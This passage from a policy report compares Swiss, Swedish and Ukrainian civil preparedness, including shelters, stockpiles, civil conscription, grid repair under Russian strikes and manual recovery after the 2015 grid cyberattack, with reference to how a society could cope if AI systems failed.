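Not all of the nine million places are ready for use, however. Swissinfo found that most shelters would need work before anyone could move in, and one builder told of a shelter with a pottery kiln inside. *Modification de l'ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (2025), by the defense ministry (DDPS), reports that ventilators and gas filters last about 40 years and that many have reached that age. Many public shelters have no beds or toilets. Regular inspections cannot establish whether the equipment would work, because an inspector can only look at a sealed filter or run a ventilator briefly. The federal office has lacked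 precise national figures on how many shelters have passed inspection and are fit for use.

A reform that took effect on 1 January 2026 tries to fix this. According to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), the duty to build or pay now also covers conversions and extensions, and cantons with too few places can impose it on smaller houses. The fee rose from a maximum of 800 francs to 1,400, which DDPS calculates as the average extra cost of a shelter place over an ordinary cellar. The homeowners' association had wanted it to stay between 465 and 930 francs. Municipalities must equip their bare public shelters. If an inspected shelter is at least 40 years old, its aged parts must be replaced within five years. Inspections can be ten years apart, so the whole renewal could take 15 years.

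Money may run short before then. The cantons held about 880 million francs in shelter fees at the end of 2022, but DDPS complains that many had charged less than they could have and some had spent the money on other things. Most cantons refuse to cover any shortfall. The federation pays separately for the civil protection service's command posts and depots. About 800 of these are at least 40 years old. The federation expects to give up three-quarters of them and renovate the other 200 for 220 million francs.

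### What the shelters are for

Planners in the 1960s expected a war that would affect the whole country, possibly with nuclear weapons. The shelters therefore have reinforced concrete shells and filters against radioactive, biological and chemical agents. According to FOCP's *Shelters* (2025), a shelter can bear at least ten tonnes per square meter, so people inside should survive if the building above collapses. It protects well against a near miss but offers little protection against a direct hit, and it cannot save people too close to a nuclear explosion.

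Long-range attacks in the war in Ukraine are sporadic, and people go to work between them. BABS now plans for repeated shelter stays of hours or days rather than weeks. Commuters can't reach a shelter near home when a missile is minutes away, so the office is looking into whether stations, tunnels and garages could protect people wherever they are.

Before 2022, several politicians wanted to abolish the shelter rule because bunkers don't protect against climate change, terrorism or cyberattacks. The office replied that war might become possible again, and that it would then be too late to start building shelters.

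The ventilator in a Swiss shelter runs on electricity but also has a hand crank, and the instructions tell owners to test both. To test the crank, they turn it and check that the needle reaches a blue mark without much effort. The crank is a useful model for other services because many automated ones lack a manual backup that an ordinary householder can test in a few minutes without software. The equipment still wears out, however, and Swissinfo reported in 2023 that manufacturers no longer made the ventilators for the smallest private shelters.

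### Stocks that companies own

Switzerland depends heavily on imports, so it requires companies to keep reserves of essential goods, called compulsory stocks. The federal government decides which goods the companies must hold and how much, but the companies own them, according to *Strategic stockpiling* by the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES). In Finland, the state owns a large part of the reserve.

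FONES's *Range of compulsory stocks* lists what the companies hold, measured against the country's average consumption:

| Goods | Consumption covered |
|---|---|
| Food, such as sugar, rice, cooking oil and bread grain | 2 to 4 months |
| Petrol, diesel and heating oil | 4.5 months |
| Aviation fuel | 3 months |
| Medicines against infections | 5 to 6 months |
| Vaccines | 4 months |
| Strong painkillers | 3 months |
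| Veterinary antibiotics | 2 months |

Switzerland also has stocks of fertilizer, animal feed, and antiviral drugs for an influenza pandemic. Some companies voluntarily hold other goods under contract, including yeast, uranium fuel rods and plastic granules for packaging. Switzerland's fuel reserve is about as large as Finland's, but its grain reserve is much smaller than Finland's.

Consumers pay for the stocks, mostly without noticing, because importers pay levies and pass them on in shop prices. The levies go into funds that the importers' own industries run, and the funds compensate the companies that store the goods. Like Finland's supply fund, this keeps the cost out of the yearly budget debate.

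According to FONES's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023), the state is supposed to step in only when business can no longer supply the country. In a severe nationwide shortage, the supply organization asks for a release of compulsory stocks and the government authorizes it by ordinance. Because this could be slow, one official, the Delegate for National Economic Supply, can release up to 20 percent of each product without a formal request, according to FONES's *Release of compulsory stocks*. For petrol and diesel, that is nearly four weeks' consumption.

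Private ownership helps in a breakdown because the goods are held by firms whose staff handle them every day and know how to move them. But a company may well track its emergency stock with the same software as its ordinary sales, so if that software fails or gives false figures, both are affected. The release procedure is also designed for a shortage of goods, so, as in Finland, it would help little if an AI failure stopped deliveries.

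Household supplies are the last reserve. FONES advises keeping a week's food and nine liters of water per person, more food than Finland's 72-hour recommendation implies.

### Who can act if the center fails

The federal government, cantons and municipalities each have their own powers in an emergency, and the cantons hold most of the powers needed in the first days. Under the federal civil protection act, each canton sets up its own command staff, directs the training and deployment of all five partner services, and must have them ready for war. The municipalities build public shelters where there are too few places and, with the cantons, plan who would go to which shelter.

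The federal government leads in war and in disasters for which it is responsible. When an event affects several cantons or the whole country, the federal government may take over coordination, and if necessary command, but only if the cantons concerned agree. A nationwide AI failure that was not an armed attack would probably begin under this rule, with the cantons in charge.

If the federal government could not communicate, or its orders had become untrustworthy, a canton would still have a command staff with the legal authority to send its police, fire crews and civil protection members where they were needed, without waiting for permission from Bern. The authority to act is one of the conditions for independent human capacity, and this arrangement meets it better than a system in which every order comes from the capital. A bad decision in one canton also need not spread to the rest.

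The arrangement has drawbacks in ordinary times, such as Geneva's shortage of shelter places and the diverted fees. It also leaves important powers and systems with the federal government. Only federal authorities can release the compulsory stocks. The federal government also runs the core of the emergency services' radio network and of the secure data network, although each canton is responsible for its own part and its power supply. A canton cut off from Bern could therefore command its own people but could not lawfully open a fuel reserve inside its borders, unless the law had given it that power in advance.

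Radio warnings are becoming less robust. The FOCP advises people to have a working radio in their shelter because the authorities will broadcast instructions by VHF. But the Federal Council wants to shut down the FM emergency radio, which costs about 20 million francs a year to run, according to a government announcement reposted by news.save.ch. The cantons would take over the sirens, while the federal government would keep the system that triggers them remotely.

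The cantons are also sharing more technology. BABS's *Digitalisierung Zivilschutz (DIZIS)* (2026) describes a joint project to handle civil protection call-ups and postponement requests digitally, probably from January 2027. This should save a good deal of paperwork, but if all 26 cantons use one system, a fault in it could stop call-ups in all of them at once, even though the cantons are legally independent. A canton could guard against this cheaply by printing its membership lists and telling members in advance where to assemble.

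The federal government has begun to look at dependence more generally. The Federal Council's *Comprehensive approach to security* (2025) presents a draft strategy whose first priority is to reduce the country's vulnerabilities and critical dependencies. A Federal Council summary, *The Security Policy Strategy of Switzerland 2026*, says the civil protection services should be able to respond to technological as well as natural hazards. The defense ministry is to report on progress by the end of 2028, nearly two years after the digital call-up system is due to start.

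## What did Sweden lose when it dismantled civil defense, and what has it rebuilt?

Sweden stopped paying for its civil preparations and closed most of its civil defense within about twenty years, while Finland kept its system and Switzerland let parts of its own age. Sweden has spent the last eleven years trying to restore what it closed. According to *Rebuilding Sweden’s crisis preparedness*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), it went from one of the best-prepared countries in Europe to one that could reportedly manage for only a week if attacked.

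### Prepared for a blockade

Cold War planners expected a war between the great powers to cut Sweden off from foreign trade even if it stayed neutral, and they prepared for this. *Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes three civilian parts of the old system. Civil protection covered rescue services, shelters and warnings. Economic defense kept the country supplied, and psychological defense kept up people's will to resist.

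Most of Sweden's civil defense shelters still exist. There are about 64,000, with room for some seven million people, according to *Civil defense shelters*, a page on the state's emergency information site, Krisinformation.se. The emergency food stock was worth 2.2 billion kronor, according to a 2019 Swedish Defence Research Agency report cited by the consultancy Macklean.

The state also contracted many companies, large and small, to keep producing particular goods in wartime or to switch to making others. These were called "K-companies." The state expected business people to take leading posts in the wartime agencies. Eriksson, Ottosson and Jansson, who study K-companies from 1962 to 2002, note that two successive agencies ran economic defense in that period.

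Keeping a factory ready for war could be much harder than storing grain, because a factory needs workers, orders and customers every week. *Rayon för rikets försörjning* (Linnarsson, 2013) describes the case of Svenska Rayon, which made a textile fiber from cellulose. Planners wanted to clothe the population in rayon if war stopped cotton imports. The company lost a great deal of money, and the state spent many millions of kronor to keep it going between 1972 and 1983. A country that wanted people to stay in practice at running its power grid or hospitals without AI would have a similar problem, because it would have to pay them to do work that AI normally did more cheaply.

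### Twenty years of closing down

Sweden dismantled its food preparedness early, between the mid-1980s and the turn of the millennium, according to Harald Svensson in *Beredskap är det nya gröna* (2025), a volume from the Swedish agricultural academy (KSLA). During the 1990s, trade within the EU replaced self-sufficiency as the basis of Swedish supply, even for war. The government argued that the security situation and conditions in the food sector allowed it to close the emergency food stocks entirely. Macklean reports that it expected to save 200 million kronor a year, or about 300 million in recent prices. That is less than 30 kronor (under €3) per resident, while Finland's supply levy raises around €12 per resident for stocks of all kinds.

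The decision was defensible given how far the threat had receded, but it assumed that Sweden could buy more food if the danger returned. Many other countries would probably be trying to buy food at the same time, as happened with masks in 2020.

Sweden stopped building shelters in 2002, after decades in which the state had paid to build and maintain them, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Sweden's emergency shelters "back in fashion"*. The second of the two economic defense agencies closed the same year. Meanwhile, the armed forces were getting rid of more than half their supplies, including large amounts of equipment for peacetime use and training, and aimed to finish by the end of 2004. Parliamentary auditors found that the armed forces had worked hastily, with arbitrary judgments and uncertain calculations. Sweden suspended peacetime conscription in 2010.

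The laws mostly survived, but Edwards and colleagues write that the loss of planning and resources had left them without practical meaning. Over the same years, Sweden built up its ability to handle peacetime crises. Some of the routines it developed later proved useful, but they were not designed for a long war.

Sweden also stopped routinely checking for weaknesses. The national food agency, Livsmedelsverket, admitted in *Livsmedelsförsörjning i ett krisperspektiv* (2011) that nobody had regularly and systematically studied the risks to the food supply for many years, because preparedness planning had ended in the 1990s. Meanwhile, the food chain had come to involve many companies and a great deal of foreign trade. Sweden had therefore lost both its stocks and much of its knowledge of what it would need to replace them.

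The order of these losses roughly follows what each thing cost to keep. Stocks need storage and replacement every year, so cutting them was an obvious saving. A concrete shelter under an apartment building costs little if nobody maintains it, and an unused law costs nothing. No government announced this as a principle, but the same pattern is likely wherever a capacity goes unused. A country could lose its capacity to manage without AI even less noticeably, because people can lose skills by relying on AI without any minister proposing a cut.

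### Seven slow years

In April 2015, the government decided to resume total defense planning. *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025), by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found that work on the civilian side began in earnest only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Civil defense had no earmarked money until 2018, when it began receiving a little over 400 million kronor a year, with more substantial sums from 2021. Most of that money went to planning, exercises and building up knowledge, according to Edwards and colleagues.

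Agencies lacked clear instructions as well as money. The government had told them to take total defense into account but had not made clear what they should achieve, by when, or how much of their ordinary work they should give up for it. Many did little or nothing. Most of those that did act concentrated on their own offices, so structured dialogue with private companies often began only toward the end of the period. Much of the funding was temporary, which made it hard to recruit staff. The food sector was an exception because the government had given agencies there a joint task and money early on. The auditors thought it should have done the same in every sector.

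In October 2022 a reform divided civil defense into sectors, such as energy, health care and transport. There are now 12 sectors, involving 67 agencies. A separate geographical structure runs from municipalities through counties and larger civil defense regions to the national government. How the two structures fit together is still partly unsettled. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the sectors should keep goods and services available, while the geographical authorities decide who gets them first. That seems sensible, but Swedish agencies are largely independent and usually cooperate rather than take orders from one another. Coordination was also a problem in the Cold War system, and *Möjligheter och utmaningar med den nya strukturen* (2025), an evaluation by Sweden's total defense analysis agency (Myndigheten för totalförsvarsanalys), likewise treats questions of leadership and responsibility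 as long-standing. An AI failure that disrupted payments, hospitals and food deliveries at the same time would severely test this arrangement.

On 1 January 2026, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) changed its name to the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar, or MCF). Its remit is to lead, direct and coordinate civil defense and to ensure that society is prepared for crisis, heightened alert and war. According to MCF's *Fortsatt allvarliga brister i Sveriges cybersäkerhetsarbete*, the National Cyber Security Centre was to take over cyber security work from MCF on 1 July 2026. If AI systems failed, the Centre would presumably investigate them while MCF tried to keep society running without them.

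### Buying back the goods

Sweden has begun to replace what it sold or closed. In 2025 it acquired an antibiotics factory, began procuring a grain reserve and developed stocks for treating serious injuries and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies, according to the defense ministry's presentation *Sverige bygger motståndskraft* (2026). The grain purchase started about 25 years after the old food stocks were gone.

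The government's proposed legislation for the new food stocks, in Regeringen's *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan*, would let officials use them in peacetime as well as in war, if an extraordinary event caused a food shortage or a serious risk of one. An AI failure that stopped food deliveries might well qualify. The state would own the goods even when a private company stored them, and the company's creditors could not seize them.

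Sweden is further behind on repairs. The Swedish National Audit Office warned in *Sluggish expansion of civil defence* (2025) that no central authority had overall leadership of construction and repair preparedness, which left doubt about who would be responsible in a crisis. In September 2026, eleven years after planning resumed, the government told MCF in *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för civilt försvar att utveckla nationell samordning* (2026) to set up a basic national ability to coordinate repairs. Stocks are fairly simple to rebuild because the state can order them from a supplier, but to repair power lines it needs to know which firms have crews and spare parts, who can call on them and which line to fix first.

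### Shelters that outlasted their upkeep

Sweden's shelters were still standing when it wanted them again, but many were in poor condition. In The Local's *What kind of state are Sweden's bomb shelters in?* (2022), an expert said builders had ruined the protection by drilling through the walls for water pipes or cables. There had been too few checks, and property owners knew too little about their duties. Many city districts built since 2002 have no shelters.

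Officials inspected or checked about 41,000 shelters between 2015 and 2025, and they planned another 2,000 checks for 2026. Repair takes longer than inspection. *Så går arbetet med upprustningen av landets skyddsrum*, from Myndigheten för civilt försvar (MCF), describes upgrades covering about 75,000 places, or roughly one percent of the total. MCF expects to finish most of these upgrades between 2026 and 2028. It is also modernizing 27 of the country's 166 largest shelters, most of which are in Stockholm. These shelters have more advanced equipment and need trained operators, so repairing the concrete and filters would not be enough.

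A new law that took effect on 1 June 2026 strengthens shelter inspections, requires municipalities to tell residents where they can take cover, and introduces "protected spaces" as an alternative to shelters. Owners and tenants must get shelters ready within 48 hours of the government declaring a heightened state of alert. Anna Thureson of the property owners' association told Fastighetstidningen, a property magazine, that owners very rarely receive compensation for upkeep, because inspections usually end with an order to fix the fault at their own expense.

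Sweden also needs people who know how to turn a storeroom into a shelter. Most of its shelters are decades old, but it is only now recruiting people to open them. *Sweden Trains Volunteers to Open Wartime Shelters*, by Teige, reports that on 4 December 2026 MCF announced a trial in the city of Karlstad to train volunteer instructors. Adult education associations will train them, and further volunteers will be recruited through the tenants' association and municipal housing. The government had warned that large landlords might be unable to prepare many shelters at once.

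### Finding the people

Edwards and colleagues explain that the total defense duty for residents aged 16 to 70 takes three forms. Some people do military service, and others do civil service in jobs such as firefighting or repairing the power grid. Everyone else comes under general national service, either in their usual jobs or in other work the authorities assign. All three apply to women as well as men.

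Sweden resumed training military conscripts in 2018, but civil conscription took longer to return. The government first revived it for a few services, then activated it generally from 1 January 2026, according to Försvarsdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder från pressträff 8 december om civilplikt*. The state can now require young people to attend an assessment and complete a long basic training for civilian work. The government also added guard duty, electronic communications and cyber security to the activities that can use civil conscripts. It widened the duty again in September 2026 (Regeringen, *Civilplikten utökas och förmågan att snabbt ställa i ordning skyddsrum stärks*, 2026).

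The municipal rescue services show how long it takes to train people. MSB, as the agency was then called, set a target of 16,000 civil conscripts by 2035, which meant enrolling another 13,000. At least 9,000 would be rescue workers and team leaders, and at least 4,000 would be specialists in areas such as mine clearance and hazardous substances. Assessment of people born in 2008 was due to start in 2026, and basic training in the autumn of 2027, building up to about 2,000 people a year. At that rate, training 13,000 people would take six and a half years. Even if everything goes to plan, Sweden will reach its target twenty years after it resumed total defense planning.

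A July 2026 bill, Regeringen's *En modern personalförsörjning av det civila försvaret* (2026), could help in a broader range of crises. It would require certain organizations to plan and staff a wartime organization in advance, and would let the conscription agency request more information about residents' education and skills to find suitable people. For an AI failure, Sweden would need a record of these skills that includes retired people who once ran a waterworks or dispatched trains by hand.

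Voluntary defense organizations supply people with special skills or local knowledge, and MCF considers them one way to fill staffing gaps. MSB proposed in its report on civil duty that volunteers could also keep order, provide simple medical care and support frightened people in the largest shelters. But some volunteers, like some of Finland's reservists, will have other wartime duties.

### How long each loss takes to repair

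The dates below are approximate, since some of the old capacity faded gradually and much of the new is unfinished.

| What Sweden had | How it disappeared | How far it had returned by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Food stocks | From the mid-1980s to about 2000 | Grain purchase began in 2025 |
| Shelters | No new ones after 2002; upkeep declined over many years | Most have been inspected, but far fewer upgraded |
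| Conscripts | Peacetime call-up suspended in 2010 | Military training since 2018; general civil duty since 2026 |
| Legal powers | Mostly remained in force | Usable, with additions since 2022 |
| Planning habits | Lapsed during the 1990s | Resumed in 2015 but serious only from about 2022 |

These intervals depend on political choices as well as practical difficulty. Sweden could have bought grain in 2016. Some of the delay also came from the seven years that passed between the decision to rebuild and any serious effort. A more determined government might have halved the time.

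Sweden could not have rebuilt everything faster, though. A government can buy a warehouse of grain in one budget year, but training new rescue workers takes instructors, training places and several yearly intakes. Planning habits may take even longer to rebuild. In the foreword to Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026* (2026), Director General Mikael Frisell writes that organizations now treat preparedness as core business rather than a side task for a few enthusiasts. That change took more than ten years, with a war nearby for the last four.

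The surviving laws may be hard to apply to an AI accident. The strongest powers, such as commandeering property and imposing general national service, come into force when the government declares a heightened state of alert, which it can do in the event of war or a threat to the country's security. If an AI system failed by accident, the government might have to argue that the failure was such a threat before it could order anyone to work. It would be better to settle beforehand whether an accident qualifies.

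### Two assessments from 2026

In its May 2026 assessment, MCF found progress in every sector. Agencies had become better at reporting what was happening and at communicating with the public, and cooperation with the other Nordic countries had grown. But MCF concluded that the pace urgently had to increase. It named gaps in staffing, repairs, infrastructure protection, and rules for allocating scarce resources. Private companies often lagged behind public agencies, because the most useful preparations seldom pay for themselves and nobody had required or funded them.

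Swedish planners want total defense to last at least three months in a major European war. *The strategic environment planning assumptions for Swedish total defence* (2026), from the Swedish armed forces, says civilian organizations should be able to manage on their own resources for at least two weeks of that time. MCF found that these organizations still needed better plans for working when most outside supplies and services were unavailable. The two-week standard would be a good start toward keeping people able to work without AI, if organizations counted AI among those outside services. Otherwise a shop might have full shelves and a generator but no way to order goods or take payment, since people in Sweden pay for most things digitally.

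MCF had little time for the assessment, used shorter questionnaires than before, and collected almost no information directly from municipalities or private companies. It admits that the results are less certain than in earlier years and that readers cannot compare the levels directly with earlier ones, because NATO membership and lessons from Ukraine have raised the requirements. The levels for each sector are secret.

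Edwards and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Europe. They describe a patchwork of resilience in which governments recognize the danger but are struggling to fund and organize a response. They regard Sweden and Finland as models for others, but find that slow implementation limits readiness even there. Their study is an initial assessment and does not measure how well each country would perform. Still, researchers from Sweden's defense research agency helped write it, and they had no obvious reason to understate their country's readiness.

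More money is now available, but it does not always produce capacity. Sweden's total defense plan for 2025 to 2030 calls for a faster build-up from what the government admits is a very low level. A new multi-year budget frame for civil defense may give agencies the stability that the auditors found lacking. NATO members have also agreed to spend 1.5 percent of national income on security-related items, including civil preparedness, though Edwards and colleagues worry that governments will stretch the definition. In 2025, agencies' development projects drew markedly less from Sweden's crisis preparedness budget than the year before, according to Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Uppföljningsrapport anslag 2:4 Krisberedskap 2025*. Several spent less than expected because purchasing was slow.

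### How much should households do?

In 2024 the authorities sent the brochure *In Case of Crisis or War* to every household, continuing a practice that dates from the Second World War. A version for business owners followed in 2026. The authorities ask households to prepare to manage without outside help for at least a week, compared with 72 hours in Finland.

Terry (2024) is suspicious of this kind of policy. In *Responsibilising Total Defence*, he examines laws, plans and official statements in Finland, Sweden and Lithuania, and argues that governments are passing responsibility for defense to individuals while encouraging them to see it as their own free choice. Officials assume that people will do their part once they know what it is. They say much less about punishment, although refusing to serve in Sweden can lead to up to four years in prison. In war, contributing is no longer a choice,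 and people who do not contribute risk being treated as if they had sided with the enemy. Ljungkvist worries that a state that expects residents to watch constantly for hidden attacks in everyday life is asking civilians to behave rather like soldiers, which could weaken civil liberties.

Terry's evidence shows what officials expect of people better than it shows what people do. His criticism still applies to the shelters, because the state once paid for their maintenance and now leaves owners to pay for most repairs. It would also apply to a government that let essential services become dependent on AI and then advised everyone to keep a week's food at home.

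The usual argument for household preparedness is that it supplements public services, freeing them to help people who cannot cope. If most families on a street have water and a way to keep warm, the municipality can send its staff to an elderly neighbor who has neither. In the national plan for protecting civilians, MSB listed people's own ability to protect themselves alongside warnings, shelters, evacuation and temporary housing (MSB's *Ny nationell plan ska stärka skyddet av civilbefolkningen vid krig*).

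This is a good reason to ask those who can prepare to do so, but it answers Terry only if public help arrives. A family with little money or storage space may be unable to keep a week's supplies, and MCF's own assessment found that much work remained to secure enough staff. The municipality also has to know who needs a visit. If its only list of elderly residents is in a system that has failed, staff may be free to help but not know whom to visit.

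## How has Ukraine's civil preparedness worked in war?

Sweden is rebuilding its civil defense in peacetime, but since 24 February 2022 Ukraine has had to use whatever it had. Its record is therefore the best recent evidence of how a modern society keeps working under sustained attack. Some of what Ukrainians relied on existed before the invasion, and they improvised much of the rest. Another government can copy the preparations, but it cannot count on its people to improvise equally well.

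### What existed before the invasion

Ukraine's law on national resistance came into force on 1 January 2022, less than eight weeks before the invasion. It provided for the Territorial Defense Forces, a branch of the armed forces with a core of about 10,000 full-time soldiers and up to 130,000 reservists, to guard their own districts. It also covered resistance in occupied areas and the training of civilians. Most of the new brigades had barely begun to recruit and train when Russia attacked. Officials in Kyiv handed out thousands of rifles to volunteers, and about 100,000 people joined the force within weeks. The law gave the volunteers commanders and legal status, but there had been no time to train them.

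Local government was better prepared. From 2014, Ukraine merged more than 10,000 small councils into about 1,470 municipalities, called *hromadas*, and let them keep a large share of local income tax. Although the reform wasn't designed for war, it meant that in 2022 many mayors had their own budgets and staff and were used to making decisions, so they could house displaced people or buy generators without waiting for Kyiv. Swiss cantons have a similar freedom to act in an emergency.

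Ukraine had also been fighting in the Donbas since 2014. It had veterans, volunteer groups that had supplied the army when the state could not, and energy companies that had repaired power lines near the front.

Soviet engineers had given Ukraine's power system plenty of spare generating capacity and a strong high-voltage network, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*. These were strengths in the war, although nobody had planned them as a defense. But Russia knew the layout and could pick out the substations whose loss would do the most damage. Ukraine had also spent years preparing to connect its grid to continental Europe's. It disconnected from the Russian grid for a planned test only hours before the invasion, never reconnected, and joined the European grid on 16 March 2022, well ahead of schedule.

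Ukraine lacked other preparations. Energy companies had planned for single failures and short outages, but Russia attacked many parts of the supply chain at once. The country held very little oil in reserve and had no proper legal framework for setting minimum stocks or releasing them. Martial law made planning harder by freeing companies from their duty to report statistics. Ukraine did not correct this until June 2025, so for more than three years analysts had no detailed figures on energy use by industry, services and households.

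### What people improvised

Volunteer groups expanded quickly in 2022. They raised money for vehicles, drones and medical kits, made camouflage nets, cooked for soldiers and evacuated people from towns under fire. Finnish associations have agreed roles in a national plan, whereas Ukrainian volunteers more often found out what was needed by calling people they knew. This was fast, but it depended on donations and working phones, and volunteers could easily overlook a town where they had no contacts.

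In November 2022, after the first large strikes on the grid, the government began opening "points of invincibility," heated rooms and tents where people could get warm, charge their phones and go online. Eventually there were thousands of them. Cafés also became unofficial warming places. According to the IEA, when networks were down, local staff visited people in person and put up signs at important locations, while people without electricity got information from battery-powered and hand-cranked radios. Any municipality could prepare such measures for an AI failure at little cost.

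Fuel supply also depended on improvisation. Russian strikes on refineries and depots caused long queues for fuel in 2022, so the government deregulated the market and private traders found new suppliers and routes. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Ukraine now imports almost all its petrol and diesel. Strikes on depots have effectively kept the country from building large reserves, but it buys from so many places that deliveries have continued.

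Ukraine's experience with fuel reserves is a warning for Finland and Switzerland, which rely on months of stored fuel. A 2023 Ukrainian law now requires suppliers to hold minimum stocks, and the IEA argues that the old reserves would have been more useful if they had been spread across many sites. Fuel stocks are better suited to an AI failure than to a war because the storage tanks would not be bombed.

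### Keeping the electricity on

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The figures below, from the IEA and Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026), show how much generating capacity Ukraine has lost and recovered.

| Period | Generating capacity |
|---|---|
| Before 2022 | About 38 GW available |
| First year of the war | 19 GW lost to occupation, destruction or damage |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW left |
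| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 3 GW restored |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW available, against demand of 18 GW |
| October 2025 to early March 2026 | More than 9 GW damaged, of which 3.5 GW partly restored |

The losses in the table overlap, because Russia often hits plants that crews have already repaired. Because of the Soviet surplus, Ukraine could lose half its original capacity and still have about as much as it needed at the January 2026 peak. Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant alone removed 6 GW, according to Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on Ukrainian energy. The three nuclear plants that Ukraine still operates provide 7.7 GW, about half of its capacity in late 2025.

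Repair crews have done the most to keep the energy system running. According to the IEA, the critical ability was restoring equipment faster than Russia could destroy it. Companies that employed their own engineers could start repairs at once, whereas the peacetime trend had been to outsource maintenance. They also kept parts on site and trained people for several jobs, so work could continue when a specialist was unavailable. The work is dangerous because Russia increasingly strikes the same site twice in quick succession. *Now on the 1,657th day* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that crews from DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, restored power to more than 900,000 homes in one week that autumn.

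The crews also need parts, and large transformers are the hardest to find. Many Ukrainian facilities need equipment built to their own specifications, and a lot of donated equipment required further engineering work before it fit. Lithuania sent two large transformers that Ukraine could install immediately, because both countries inherited the same Soviet voltage levels.

Ukraine now has a national transformer reserve and a system of equipment hubs. In its March 2026 report, the Ministry of Energy said that the hubs had received 1,713 tonnes from partners and sent 3,336 tonnes to energy companies, which suggests that they were running down their stocks. *Request for help from the embassy January 2026*, a Ukrainian appeal for equipment, said that energy companies had no power transformers left in reserve.

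When there is too little electricity, the grid operator cuts off districts in turn, following an hourly schedule. This prevents an uncontrolled collapse and lets people plan when to cook or charge a phone. The outages are still a severe hardship. The IEA counts 1,951 hours of them for households in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. Voluntary saving also reduced demand, but much of the drop in demand came from factories that had closed or that Russia had destroyed.

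Hospitals, water utilities and shops use diesel generators during outages. Their fuel is expensive to store, and demand for it rises whenever the grid fails. OSW thinks generators were the main reason fuel imports rose so sharply in the winter of 2025–26. Some hospitals have added solar panels and batteries. One in Zhytomyr can run its intensive care unit and surgical department on them for several hours.

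Ukraine is also replacing some large power plants with many small sources. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of the centralized generating capacity, but only 7 percent of the distributed capacity. These figures somewhat overstate how well small sources withstand attack, since a missile does more harm when it hits a big plant, and Russia may not have targeted the small ones. But small units are easier to replace, and some can keep a neighborhood supplied when the main grid is down. In the Vinnytsia region, a utility and a small hydropower operator have set up five local networks that can do this.

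By March 2026 Ukraine had put about 0.9 GW of distributed generation into service, which is useful for hospitals and waterworks but small beside the 9 GW that Russia had damaged over the winter. The IEA reports that grid-management platforms with AI-enabled decision-making became essential for coordinating so many small sources, and warns that each unit is a possible entry point for hackers. A city that adds small generators to avoid depending on one power plant could therefore end up depending on one program. It would be safer if someone who had practiced could also run each local network without the platform.

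Imports made up part of the shortfall. Ukraine was still a net exporter of electricity in September 2025. In October, imports rose to 353,900 megawatt-hours, two and a half times the September figure, according to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank. By February 2026, monthly imports had reached 1.26 million megawatt-hours, and OSW estimates imports covered about 20 percent of consumption over the winter. Nearly half of February's imports came from Hungary. During a dispute over Russian oil, Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop supplying electricity. Neither restricted normal exports, though Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies.

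### The winter of 2025–26 and the months since

The grid survived the winter, but Kyiv's heating came close to failing. Many Ukrainian apartment buildings get their heat from plants that also generate electricity, so a single strike can stop both. OSW reports that about 6,000 of the city's roughly 11,000 apartment buildings went without heat for days on several occasions, affecting some two million people. Temperatures fell as low as 12°C in many homes.

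In early February, Russia destroyed the Darnytska plant, which had heated about 1,100 buildings. Workers had to drain the buildings' radiators to keep them from freezing, and old pipes often burst when hot water returned. On 31 January, failures had also cascaded across seven Ukrainian regions and into Moldova.

Preparations for the following winter were slow. The government told each region to write a resilience plan covering electricity, heat, water and sewage, at a total cost of about €5 billion. In September, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported that the plans were only 47 percent complete. The IEA finds that simple barriers such as sandbags and reinforced concrete reduce damage from indirect hits by about half. But *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Ukraine had shielded only a third of its transformers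 by mid-November. Repairs around Kyiv were taking four days, and almost 700,000 families across the country had no power. Ukrinform's *Графіки відключення світла у неділю цілодобово діятимуть у більшості областей* (2026) announced round-the-clock planned outages in most regions for 6 December.

### The grid attack of December 2015

The Ukrainian case most useful for planning for loss of control over AI happened six years before the full-scale invasion. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a program at the US Idaho National Laboratory. The first public figure, 80,000, covered only one of the companies. Experts widely regard this as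 the first power outage caused by a cyberattack. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia.

The hackers had months to learn how the three distributors worked before striking them all within 30 minutes. CyOTE traces their preparations to emails in May 2014 that probably tricked staff into letting the hackers in. A summary by the law firm Hunton dates their reconnaissance of the distributors' systems to about six months before the attack.

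They also tried to prevent a recovery. An investigator quoted by Insurance Journal (2016) said they "sort of blinded" the operators "in every way possible." According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security, the attackers flooded the call centers with fake calls, wiped workstations, corrupted the converters that linked the control network to equipment in the substations, and tampered with the backup power supplies.

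The companies' staff cut the infected computers off from the grid, drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power came back within one to six hours. Restoring the computer systems took months, during which operators had limited remote control.

Older equipment helped because the breakers still had a manual mechanism. Workers could close by hand the breakers that the hackers had opened with false commands, and the hackers could not stop them. The companies also still employed people who knew where to go and what to do. A utility that had removed the manual controls to save money, or that had no crews nearby, would have had to repair its software first. The hand crank on a Swiss shelter's ventilator is a similar backup on a smaller scale.

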